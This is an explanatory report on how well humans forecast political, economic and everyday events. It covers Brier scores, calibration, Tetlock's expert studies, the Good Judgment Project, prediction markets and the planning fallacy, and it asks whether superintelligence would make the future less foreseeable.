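# How well humans predict the future, and whether the limits of forecasting make superintelligence's effects less foreseeable

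## What counts as predicting well?

Forecasting means stating what will happen, or how likely it is, before anyone knows the outcome. Meteorologists have scored one another's forecasts since the 1880s, and psychologists have scored experts' forecasts about politics and the economy since the 1980s. Their records show which parts of the future people can foresee, and how far ahead. They also bear on the claim that people will lose the ability to foresee events once machines become far more intelligent than humans. Weighing that claim first requires a way to tell a good forecast from a bad one.

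### Predictions that nobody can score

In November 2010 a group of economists, academics and money managers wrote an open letter to Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, warning that his plan to buy bonds on a large scale would "risk currency debasement and inflation" (republished by the Hoover Institution). Four years later inflation was muted, but the signatories stood by their warning when Bloomberg contacted them for *Fed critics say 10 letter warning inflation still right* (2014). We can't settle whether they were wrong because they had not said how much inflation they meant, by when, or how likely it was, so a burst of inflation in 2030 would fit their wording as well as one in 2011.

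A forecast can name a date and a clear event and still be too vague to judge. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run the best-known studies of political forecasting, gives the example of Greece in Wharton Magazine's *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It*. Someone who says that Greece could leave the eurozone by the end of 2017 might mean a probability of 1% or of 99%. The speaker was not wrong when Greece stayed, but could have claimed the credit if it had left. In a class for Edge (2015), Tetlock said that this vagueness is quite rational for pundits, who want to keep their followers and know that surprises will happen.

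Vague words also mislead people who are trying hard to be clear. In March 1951 the US intelligence community issued an estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped to produce the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had in mind about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, but the official had read it as much lower. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board that had agreed on the wording, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

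The problem has not gone away. Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, reports an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people put numbers on 19 such phrases. They disagreed most about "realistic possibility", which officially means 40–50% in the UK. When Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, worked through the data, he found that the middle four-fifths of answers for that phrase stretched from 25% to 80%. Even "likely" covered 60% to 85%. (These were mostly educated native speakers of English, so a broader public might well disagree more.)

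Kent's remedy was a chart that tied a handful of words to numbers, with "probable" at 75%, give or take 12 points. Some colleagues resisted, and one accused him of giving language a bogus precision. The objection has some merit, since an analyst who writes 75% can rarely explain why it is not 70%. But writing "probable" instead only makes the imprecision harder to see and the forecast harder to check. A *probability forecast* gives the likelihood of a well-defined event as a number from 0 to 100%, so anyone can score it once the outcome is known.

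### The Brier score

Suppose two forecasters, Ann and Ben, answer the same five yes-or-no questions about a country's coming year. Ann gives every event a 50% chance. Ben follows the news and varies his answers. Two of the five events happen. Each forecast's score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

| Question | Outcome | Ann | Ann's squared gap | Ben | Ben's squared gap |
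|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the governing party win the election? | Yes (1) | 50% | 0.25 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Does the economy enter a recession? | No (0) | 50% | 0.25 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Does the finance minister resign? | Yes (1) | 50% | 0.25 | 40% | 0.36 |
| Does the central bank raise interest rates? | No (0) | 50% | 0.25 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Does the border dispute turn into fighting? | No (0) | 50% | 0.25 | 10% | 0.01 |
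| **Average (Brier score)** | | | **0.25** | | **0.102** |

The average of the squared gaps is the *Brier score*. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. As University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* points out, someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens. Ben does much better than that, even though he thought the finance minister would probably stay.

Ben would have scored worse if he had rounded his forecasts to certainties. With 100% for the election and 0% for the rest, he would have made four perfect forecasts and one total miss, for a score of 0.2, nearly twice as bad as before. The meteorologist Glenn Brier wanted a score that forecasters couldn't improve by writing down something other than what they believed, and his *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) showed that squaring the gaps has this effect.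 For example, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% gets her best expected score by saying 70%, which is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. She can expect 0.30 if she says 100% and 0.25 if she says 50%.

Brier added the gap for "rain" to the gap for "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large as scores that count only one gap. Many studies still use his version, and this report halves their figures from here on. In Brier's example, ten forecasts of rain scored 0.095 after halving.

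### Calibration and discrimination

A Brier score mixes two abilities. The first is *calibration*, which is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies. Of all the events to which a forecaster gives a 70% chance, about 70% should happen. Calibration also gives a sensible meaning to "a 70% chance of rain tomorrow", even though tomorrow comes only once, because we can group tomorrow with all the other days on which the forecaster said 70% and count how many were wet. This doesn't require tomorrow's rain to have a true probability. The statistician David Spiegelhalter argues in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist* that there is no true probability for the forecaster to match outside a few special cases, such as dice and roulette wheels.

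The other ability is *discrimination*, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Ben discriminates fairly well, but Ann does not discriminate at all because she gives every question the same probability.

A third forecaster, Cara, knows nothing about the country, but she has looked up similar countries and found that events of this kind happen there two times in five. The frequency of a kind of event in a reference class of similar cases is called its *base rate*. Cara gives each of the five events a 40% chance. Two of them happen, as her forecasts implied, so her calibration is perfect. But her Brier score is 0.24, hardly better than Ann's, and she could not tell anyone which of the five events to prepare for.

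The arithmetic behind this is neat. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, set out the standard result that the Brier score is the sum of two parts. One is the calibration error, the squared distance between each stated probability and the frequency with which events given that probability occurred. The other part, which they call refinement, is the variation left among events that received the same forecast, and it shrinks as discrimination improves. Ann's 0.25 consists of 0.01 for calibration, because she said 50% where the truth was 40%, and 0.24 for lumping all five events together. Cara removes the 0.01 and keeps the 0.24. (Ben's calibration is impossible to judge from five questions on which he gave five different numbers. It takes many forecasts, usually hundreds.)

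Foster and Hart give the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and scores 0. Another says 50% every day and scores 0.25. Both are perfectly calibrated in the long run, but only the first helps someone planning a picnic. A forecaster who said 75% before each wet day and 25% before each dry one would be badly calibrated but far more useful than the one who always says 50%. A listener who noticed the pattern could correct the 75% and 25% forecasts to make them perfect, but no correction could make a constant 50% distinguish wet days from dry ones.

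Good calibration isn't evidence of insight. Foster and the economist Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee good calibration over the long run whatever the weather turns out to be. Their method uses some randomization and, as *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) notes, requires no knowledge of what produces the events. So when someone advertises excellent calibration, it is worth asking how well the forecasts distinguished events that happened from those that didn't. Calibration still matters to anyone who has to act on the forecasts, because a person deciding whether to buy flood insurance needs floods to follow 10% forecasts about 10% of the time.

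### Better than what?

In 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of a tornado forecasting experiment. About twice a day, he had marked each of 18 districts as favorable or unfavorable for tornadoes. Of his 2,803 forecasts, 96.6% were right. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that Finley would have been right 98.2% of the time if he had always forecast "no tornado" (Murphy 1996, *The Finley Affair*).

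Finley's forecasts were better than Gilbert's comparison suggests. Finley announced tornadoes 100 times, and 28 of them came. Someone scattering 100 warnings at random would have hit about two, so Finley could clearly tell when a tornado was more likely. His mistake was to say "tornado" when the evidence supported something like "28%". If his warnings are scored as 28% forecasts and his all-clears as 0.9% forecasts, using frequencies known only in hindsight, his Brier score is 0.0153. Always forecasting the base rate of 1.8% would have scored 0.0179. Finley was therefore about 14% better than the base rate, a modest improvement that the 96.6% figure doesn't show.

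The standard measure for this kind of comparison is the *skill score*, which is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to a baseline's. A score of 1 means the forecasts were perfect, 0 means they were no better than the baseline, and a negative score means they were worse. Ben's skill score is 0.59 with Ann as the baseline and 0.575 with Cara as the baseline.

The right baseline depends on what one wants to know. The weakest is chance, which spreads probability evenly over the possible answers. With two answers, each gets 50%. Collins's *Expert Political Judgment* describes Tetlock's first large study, in which experts rated three possible outcomes for each question, so chance gives each outcome a third. The base rate is harder to beat, and the *status quo forecast*, which says that things will stay as they are, often is too. A simple statistical model that a clerk could run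 is harder still. In the town where it rains every other day, a meteorologist with a Brier score of 0.05 would do much better than chance but worse than the rule "the opposite of today". An expert who beats only chance has shown some knowledge of the subject, but not that the forecasts are worth paying for.

Baselines also guard against misleading comparisons between scores. Brier scores depend heavily on how hard the questions are, so training slides from the US weather agency NOAA warn against comparing them across different samples. A tornado forecaster can score below 0.02 by always forecasting the base rate. In the tournament that produced the superforecasters (people selected for top accuracy), the organizers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90% (Kokotajlo, 2019, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*). On questions like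 those, a perfectly calibrated person who is always 80% sure gets a respectable score of 0.16.

### A covered coin and a coin in the hand

A forecaster may do no better than a baseline because they forecast poorly or because the question is hard to predict. Spiegelhalter illustrates the difference with a coin. Before tossing it, he asks people for the probability of heads, and they readily answer 50%. He then tosses it, looks at the result, covers it up and asks again. Most people hesitate, then repeat 50%.

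After the coin lands, the audience's probability is still 50%, but their uncertainty is now only ignorance, or *epistemic* uncertainty. Spiegelhalter, who has peeked, can say 100% or 0% and get a perfect Brier score of 0, while his audience scores 0.25. Before the toss, nobody in the room could expect to beat 0.25, because the uncertainty was *irreducible*, or aleatoric, meaning that no forecaster could have removed it with the information obtainable at the time. Irreducible uncertainty limits how low a Brier score can be over the long run, to 0.25 for independent events that each have a 50% chance, and to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 where some pattern in the weather makes rain 90% likely.

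That definition depends on what information is "obtainable at the time", which varies between observers. A tossed coin obeys the laws of mechanics, so a machine that measured the flick of the thumb precisely enough might predict the result before the coin lands. Uncertainty that is irreducible for a person with bare eyes may therefore be reducible for someone with better instruments. People also can't always tell which kind of uncertainty they face. Spiegelhalter sometimes performs his demonstration with a two-headed coin, in which case the audience's first answer of 50% reflects their ignorance of the coin rather than chance.

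Human affairs contain both kinds. Kent gave the example of an airfield photographed by a reconnaissance plane. The people who built it know whether it is a military airfield. But they may not have decided whether to lengthen the runway, in which case the answer is something that, in Kent's words, "no man alive can know". Spies can help with the first question, but for the second there may be no decision to discover. An analyst can still study the builders' interests and habits and arrive at odds better than even.

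### Three meanings of "unforeseeable"

A *superintelligence* is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on building one, uses a slightly stronger description, an AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The *event horizon thesis*, which the forum LessWrong traces to the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, is the claim that humans cannot foresee what happens once superintelligence exists. How strong this claim is depends on what "foresee" means.

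A claim that the future is unforeseeable might be about its details. Such a future can still be quite predictable in the respects that people care about. For example, nobody can predict the order of heads and tails in a hundred coin tosses, but anyone who knows a little statistics can say with more than 99% confidence that there will be between 35 and 65 heads.

It might concern odds. A single coin toss is unforeseeable in this sense because no one's probabilities will beat always saying 50% in the long run. The forecaster knows everything that could happen and can even be perfectly calibrated, like Cara, but can't tell which tosses are more likely to land heads. Calling the effects of superintelligence unforeseeable *in their odds* means that no human forecast of them would beat a baseline.

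A future can also be unforeseeable *in its range*, when nobody can list all the possible outcomes. Brier's formula requires a list that covers everything that can happen before any forecast can be scored. A general asked in 1850 to divide 100% among the weapons that would matter most a century later could have listed rifles, cannon and warships, but not the atomic bomb. A wise general would have given a large share to "something else", but he could not have prepared for it.

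An argument for one of these claims does not establish the others. For example, a proof that no human could guess a superintelligence's next move would show that the details are unpredictable, but it might not show that the odds or the range of outcomes are.

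## How accurate are human forecasts of political and world events?

Over almost 20 years, Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 people who followed politics and economics for a living, and checked whether they came true. These experts included economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. The project, reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), is the best-known test of how well experts foresee public events, but its findings are widely misreported.

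### Experts against the baselines

Each question offered three possible outcomes. For example, a government might lose ground, hold its position or grow stronger at the next election, or an economy might grow by less than 1.75%, by 1.75% to 3.25%, or by more. Collins explains in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that the experts rated how likely each outcome was from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10. A rating of 7 therefore meant a 70% chance.

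Tetlock compared the answers with several baselines. The weakest was chance (a third for each outcome), which he compares to a chimpanzee throwing darts. Gardner and Tetlock (2011) report in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that the average expert was slightly more accurate than chance and slightly less accurate than simple rules that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models, which are more elaborate than those rules, beat every group of humans.

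Experts answering questions in their own field struggled to do better than experts from other fields. But some education in world affairs mattered, because a group of Berkeley psychology undergraduates did much worse than the experts and worse than random guessing.

Overconfidence alone can make a forecaster do worse than chance. Suppose she always gives 80% to her favorite of the three outcomes and 10% to each of the others. If her favorite comes true half the time, she knows something, since a random pick would be right only a third of the time. Yet her Brier score is 0.38 (adding the squared gaps for all three outcomes and halving the total), which is worse than the chimp's 0.33. She would have to be right 57% of the time to match it. So a forecaster who scores close to the chimp may know a fair amount but greatly overestimate how much she knows.

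### Were the questions too hard?

Popular accounts of these findings leave out the word "slightly". The Journal of Accountancy, for instance, wrote that the experts' forecasts were no more likely to be accurate than monkeys' dart throws. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reject this reading and blame it on reviewers who were eager to expose false expertise.

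The economist Bryan Caplan thinks even the correct version of Tetlock's finding is too hard on experts. In Bet On It's *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* (2007), he argues that Tetlock's questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps". They were too hard because Tetlock deliberately left out questions that experts would consider dumb. An earlier post, Bet On It's *Tackling Tetlock*, points out that those are the questions on which a field has reached a solid consensus, so the study provides little evidence about whether experts are right when they agree.

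Tetlock's questions were too easy for random guessing because he had already divided the possible answers into sensible categories. Someone who knew nothing about economics might guess that a rich country's economy will grow by 40% next year. Random guessing can't produce that mistake when the guesses are spread over three ranges that a knowledgeable person drew up.

Caplan is right about the comparison with the chimp, but his argument does little to defend the experts against the comparison with a rule that predicts more of the same. If Tetlock had asked easy questions, such as whether France would invade Spain, the experts would have scored almost perfectly, but so would the rule. Collins accepts Caplan's point but still considers simple extrapolation the proper baseline, and the experts did badly against it.

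A better defense of the experts is that they had little reason to try hard. Tetlock had promised them anonymity to persuade wary professionals to take part, so no one's reputation was at stake, and many probably answered without much thought. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) concede in *Forecasting Tournaments* that Tetlock had not designed the study to bring out people's best performance.

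### Foxes and hedgehogs

The averages hid a large difference between two kinds of expert, which Tetlock called foxes and hedgehogs. He took the names from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who had taken them from a line of Greek poetry about a fox that knows many things and a hedgehog that knows one big thing. Hedgehogs explain most events with a single grand idea, like simple accounts, and call things "certain" or "impossible" more often than other experts do. Foxes draw on many sources and methods, doubt that any one theory covers everything, and often use words like "however".

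Hedgehogs, the experts who interpret events through one big idea, were as a group less accurate than random guessing. Foxes, who draw on many ideas, beat random guessing and sometimes extrapolation from past trends, though not by much. Experts' political ideology, qualifications and access to classified information made no such difference to their accuracy.

Foxes were also better at changing their minds. Tetlock used the odds that experts had stated in advance to calculate how far they should have shifted their views once they knew the outcome. After a surprise, foxes shifted about 59% as far as they should have, and hedgehogs only 19%. When events proved them right, hedgehogs shifted 80% as far as they should have and foxes 60%, according to Steve LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter summary of the book. Many experts excused their own wrong forecasts as near misses, but almost none excused their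 rivals' wrong forecasts in the same way.

Relying on many hedgehogs who disagree is much less risky than relying on one. Collins notes that the average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of all the foxes' forecasts, and more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs. The hedgehogs held very different grand ideas, so their extreme errors partly canceled out.

Foxes can give too much weight to the many possibilities they imagine. When Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, their probabilities added up to 100%, as they should. When he split the same question into detailed scenarios, the average total rose to 158%, and among foxes it reached 209%. Each scenario sounded plausible once it was spelled out. Even with the numbers rescaled to 100%, the foxes were no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

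These findings show that foxes forecast better than hedgehogs, but not that a person would forecast better by thinking like a fox. Testing that requires an experiment, and US intelligence agencies paid for a very large one.

### The IARPA tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based teams had to submit daily probabilities for every open question. IARPA wrote the questions, which had to matter to US policy, have a clear answer and usually resolve within a year. They also had to be hard enough that a reasonable forecast would fall between 10% and 90%. For example, IARPA asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 1, 2012, and whether Cardinal Peter Turkson would be the next pope.

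Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They recruited more than 2,000 volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. The volunteers were unusually well educated; nearly all had a degree, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. But few forecast for a living, and they received only $150 each for the first year, regardless of accuracy.

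The project randomly assigned many of its volunteers to different working conditions to measure what caused people to improve. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiment. Some volunteers took a 45-minute online course in probability, which taught them to look up how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Some worked in online teams, where they shared news and criticized one another's reasoning, while others worked alone. At the end of the first year, the project named the top 2% of its forecasters *superforecasters* and put 60 of them into five elite teams.

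The table gives average Brier scores for the second year, on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Working alone, training | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Team, no training | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Team, training | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

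Someone who gave even odds to every possible answer would have scored about 0.265 that year. Untrained people working alone did only a little better in a question's first week, which fits Tetlock's earlier results. Superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as the untrained people were in its last.

Forty-five minutes of training improved the scores of people working alone by 8% or 9%. It helped people in teams less, and in the first week the trained teams did slightly worse than the untrained ones. Some of the "untrained" people had taken a different course the year before, which probably made the effect of training look smaller than it was. Teamwork helped more than training did, and its advantage was largest near the end of a question, when there was more news to share.

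### What the Good Judgment Project did with the forecasts

The project combined its volunteers' forecasts before submitting them to IARPA, and how it combined them made more difference than either training or teamwork. Its best method gave more weight to people with good records and to recent forecasts, then pushed the resulting average away from 50%, a step called *extremizing*.

An average forecast can be too cautious when the forecasters have different evidence, which is a good reason to push it toward certainty. Suppose three people each give an event a 70% chance. One has read the opinion polls, another knows how the army is behaving, and a third has studied similar crises. Anyone who had all of this evidence would be more than 70% confident, but the plain average is still 70%. One simple remedy is to convert the average into odds and raise the odds to a power. For instance, 70% is odds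 of 7 to 3, and squaring them gives 49 to 9, or about 84%.

Extremizing the average can backfire when forecasters rely on the same evidence. If everyone says 70% because they read the same newspaper article, the average should stay at 70%. The right amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, which has to be estimated from past questions.

Tetlock and colleagues put the benefit of these statistical methods at 35% over a plain average. They estimated a benefit of about 10% from training and roughly another 10% from working in teams or prediction markets. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters accounted for about 10% of the project's lead over the other teams. These figures come from different comparisons, so they can't be added together. The project's best method beat the plain average of untrained people working alone by 60%, and beat the other teams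 by 40%. It was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts. After two years, IARPA stopped funding the other four teams.

More famously, the project beat intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. Kokotajlo quotes a margin of 25% to 30% over a prediction market run among the analysts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* credits the win to the project's best aggregation method, which is a more cautious reading than the common one that superforecasters beat spies. The contest compared methods of pooling opinions as well as groups of people, so it doesn't tell us how a typical superforecaster would do against a typical analyst.

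### Are superforecasters just lucky?

Luck can't explain most of the difference in accuracy between forecasters. If 2,000 people guessed at random, some would do very well in the first year, but as a group those people would drop back toward the average in the second. The best first-year forecasters did not. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and across all forecasters the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65. Luck did play a part, since some individuals fell out of the top 2%.

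It is less clear how much of the superforecasters' performance came from ability. The project had given them a flattering title and clever teammates, and they responded by working hard, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question in the second year while members of ordinary teams made 1.6. The project did not assign people to be superforecasters at random, so the experiment can't separate the effect of talent from the effects of effort and clever teammates. Tetlock and colleagues ask how well ordinary forecasters would have done with a similarly encouraging label.

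Volunteers who were more intelligent, more open-minded or more knowledgeable about politics tended to forecast more accurately. The link with open-mindedness fits Tetlock's earlier findings about foxes.

### How often "certain" events happened

To judge whether to trust a forecast of 80%, a decision-maker needs to know how well calibrated the forecaster is, which a high tournament rank doesn't show. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) examined 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 of the project's volunteers made on 344 questions over three years. They checked how often the outcome each person thought most likely actually happened. On average, people were 65.4% confident in that outcome and were right 63.3% of the time.

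That gap is very small, and much smaller than the 9 points that an earlier review of laboratory studies had estimated. Untrained people working alone were overconfident by 4.3 points, compared with only 0.7 for trained people in teams. Teamwork reduced overconfidence mainly by helping people be right more often, while training did so mainly by making them less sure of themselves.

The exception was forecasts made with 100% confidence, which made up 7.8% of the total and were right only 84% of the time. Forecasts made with 95% confidence were right 90% of the time. Most of the overconfidence came from people who said they were certain soon after a question opened and then didn't revise their forecast. Mellers and colleagues found that forecasts of 100% were right about 70% of the time when made in the first fifth of the period a question was open, and about 90% of the time when made in the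 last fifth.

Moore and colleagues also asked the volunteers to rate their own expertise on each question, and the ratings had almost no relation to accuracy or calibration. Calibration also did not improve with years of experience in the tournament, even though the volunteers regularly saw their scores.

### Social scientists and simple models

The tournament showed that selected, well-organized amateurs can forecast events well, but it left open whether social scientists can forecast how society will change. Igor Grossmann and colleagues tested this in *Insights into the Accuracy of Social Scientists' Forecasts of Societal Change* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2023). In 2020 they gave teams of social scientists past data on topics such as life satisfaction, political polarization, and racial and gender bias in the United States, and asked for monthly forecasts covering the next year. In the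 first round, 86 teams made 359 forecasts. Six months later, those teams could revise their forecasts using new data, and other teams could join. In this second round, 120 teams made 546 forecasts.

On average, the social scientists did no better than simple statistical models that predicted the historical average, assumed the latest value would persist apart from random changes, or extended a straight line. They also did no better than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. Tetlock had found something similar with political experts, although the subjects and the kind of forecast were quite different.

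Teams did better if they had studied the subject they were forecasting, and so did teams that used simpler models and relied on past data. The forecasts covered the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, when people's feelings and behavior were unusually hard to predict. But the simple models were tested on the same period, and they used no knowledge of psychology.

### Prediction markets

Another way to combine opinions is to let people bet. In a *prediction market*, traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract costs 30 cents, a trader who thinks the event has a 50% chance expects to gain 20 cents by buying it. Such purchases raise the price until traders no longer expect to gain by buying, so people read the price as a probability.

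The Good Judgment Project ran prediction markets alongside its teams. Kokotajlo quotes Tetlock as saying that the markets beat ordinary teams by about 20% and that teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15% to 30%. Tetlock and colleagues had earlier called teams and markets about equally helpful, so it is less certain that markets beat ordinary teams than that superforecasters beat both.

Public markets have since grown far larger than those experiments. Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket now exchange billions of dollars a month, mostly on sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections. An analysis in Asterisk (2026) covered both platforms from January 2024 to March 2026. It excluded markets that could not inform anyone's decisions, which left 6,797 of about 194,000. It then compared each market's prices 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement with the outcome.

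In theory, more money should attract better-informed traders and make prices more accurate. That held for markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample. For shorter ones the author found no statistically significant relationship between the amount traded and accuracy. The accuracy of the potentially useful markets improved until early 2025 and has not improved since. Their Brier scores have even become slightly worse. (The mix of questions may have changed as well, so this doesn't prove that traders have stopped getting better.)

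Prediction markets have had some notable successes. In June 2025, when US bombers were already on their way to strike Iran's nuclear program, market prices implied a 58% chance of strikes that week, while many Middle East experts dismissed the idea.

Prediction markets seem least reliable where few people trade. In 2021 Kalshi offered weekly markets on Covid-19, with only about $8,000 traded on each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, traders gave a 3% chance that German cases would exceed 35,000 in the week ending December 28, and they did. One such miss proves little, since events given a 3% chance should happen 3% of the time, but one analysis found several big misses among these markets. It also found that health and climate questions generally attract few traders. A story usually has to be in the news before enough people will bet on it, so markets are better at tracking known risks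 than at discovering new ones.

The companies that run prediction markets advertise them as truth machines. A former chief technology officer of Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts without betting, argues in Asterisk that these companies have not shown their prices to be more accurate than older forecasting methods. He could not compare the markets with Metaculus because too few questions appeared on both. He has interests on both sides of the argument because of his former job and because he now runs a company that sells AI forecasts, which may compete with both Metaculus and the markets.

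### Which questions people forecast well

People do better when evidence about the answer arrives before the event. A government that is about to lose office usually loses votes or allies first, and attentive forecasters can raise their probabilities as it does. This is part of the reason why scores in the IARPA tournament improved so much between a question's first week and its last. (The mere passage of time also helps, because every quiet day makes it less likely that something will happen before the deadline.)

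Events that depend on one person's sudden act come without warning. In September 2011 IARPA asked whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks went by. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with broken glass. Trained teams had reasoned well, but their average score of 0.72 on this question was worse than the 0.655 of untrained people working alone.

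Uprisings are hard to predict for a related reason. Intelligence analysts knew for years that Tunisia and Egypt were ripe for unrest, but not when it would break out. Gardner and Tetlock describe an Egyptian deciding whether to join a protest in Cairo. If many others go, she is fairly safe and the protest may succeed, but if few go, the police may arrest her. Everyone else faces the same choice, so the outcome depends on what millions of people expect one another to do, and a rumor can change those expectations within hours.

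Specialist knowledge helps with some questions and not others. Gardner and Tetlock think its benefits diminish quickly as knowledge grows, and that in politics and economics a careful reader of a good newspaper is already close to the point where more knowledge adds little. But in the forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues scored in 2022, specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, though not at predicting changes to borders. A likely reason is that a nuclear program needs reactors and enrichment plants, which take years to build and which specialists can recognize, while the break-up of a state requires nothing equivalent.

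Every score in this section also depends on someone having thought to ask the question. *The Economist*'s annual forecast for 2011, published in late 2010, contained no hint of the Arab uprisings, the Japanese tsunami or the killing of Osama bin Laden, and Gardner and Tetlock knew of no other forecaster who had foreseen even one of them. The rules of IARPA's tournament would probably have excluded such events anyway, because they would have looked less than 10% likely. The same rules excluded thousands of questions that almost anyone could have answered correctly. The tournament therefore measured how well people forecast events that were already in doubt, not how much of the coming year they could have foreseen.

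## How well do people predict everyday life?

Most forecasts people make are about their own lives, such as when they will finish a job, whether they will vote, or where they will be on Thursday afternoon. They know far more about these subjects than about foreign politics and have some control over the result. Even so, they are often much more overconfident about themselves than the volunteers in the IARPA tournament were about world events.

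### Forecasts about oneself

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 University of Waterloo students in the last semester of an honors thesis when they would hand it in. The students' best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5 days, not counting four who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Fewer than a third finished by the date they predicted. The researchers also asked when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half met even that date.

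The *planning fallacy* is the belief that one's own project will go to plan, held by people who know that most similar projects have run late. It affects small jobs too. In a second study, students named tasks they meant to finish within a week, such as fixing a bicycle or writing an essay. They expected the schoolwork to take 5.8 days and it took 10.7. On average they were 74% sure of finishing it in the time they predicted, but only 37% did. In the tournament, the gap between confidence and accuracy was only about two points. Students who knew that the researchers would check their predictions were equally optimistic, so the optimism wasn't just an attempt to look good.

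To find out why, the researchers asked other students to think aloud while predicting. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for the task, and only 1% were about problems they had run into before. When students did recall a missed target, they tended to blame a one-off problem. In another experiment, the optimism disappeared when the researchers told students to connect their past experience with the new forecast.

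The thesis students' forecasts were still useful. Students who expected to take longer usually did, and the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77. Their estimates were generally too short, but a supervisor who multiplied each one by 1.6 would have been about right on average.

People are also too optimistic about how well they will behave. In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (Epley and Dunning, 2000), 83% of students said before a charity flower sale that they would buy a flower, and they guessed that 56% of their peers would. Only 43% bought one, so the students overestimated their own generosity by 40 percentage points and their peers' by 13. Research on voting and on cooperation in experiments has found similar results, according to an article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society.

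The students guessed a base rate, which is how many of their peers would buy a flower and not which ones, so their guesses don't show that other people know us better than we know ourselves. Outsiders also have biases. When Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when another student would finish a task, the observers expected it to take longer than it did.

### Where will you be in an hour?

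Routine is easier to forecast. In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2010) set out to calculate how often the best possible forecaster could correctly predict a person's location. They used three months of billing records from 50,000 mobile phone users. Each time someone used their phone, the company logged the nearest tower, which placed the person within an area of about 3 square kilometers. The researchers turned these records into an hourly sequence of towers for each person.

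They then estimated the *entropy* of each sequence, which measures how uncertain the next location is to someone who knows the person's past movements. Each additional bit of entropy doubles the number of equally likely possibilities. A typical user who moved at random among his usual places would have had an entropy of 6 bits, equivalent to 64 equally likely locations. The actual entropy was about 0.8 bits, equivalent to fewer than two locations.

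A result called Fano's inequality turns entropy into a limit on accuracy. If a person moves among N places and has entropy S, the highest possible share of correct guesses, Π, is the solution of

S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1),

where H(Π) = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π). The right-hand side is the most uncertainty that can remain when a forecaster is right a share Π of the time. H(Π) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. The rest is the uncertainty about where the person is when the guess is wrong, on the assumption that all the other places are equally likely.

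For example, a forecaster who is right 99% of the time about someone who visits 64 places can have at most 0.14 bits of uncertainty left. The typical user's movements contain 0.8 bits of uncertainty, so nobody could predict them that accurately. The highest possible accuracy is about 93%, which is the limit Song and colleagues found for most users. This limit hardly varied with age or sex, and people who regularly traveled hundreds of kilometers were as predictable as those who stayed within ten kilometers.

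The 93% figure was an upper limit on how accurately people's locations could be predicted, and no one had achieved it. The university's press office announced the result as *Human behavior is 93 percent predictable, research shows* (2010), although the researchers had studied only where people are. Guessing the place where a person is usually found at a given hour of the week was right about 70% of the time. This method was most accurate at night, at around 90%, and least accurate around lunchtime and the journey home.

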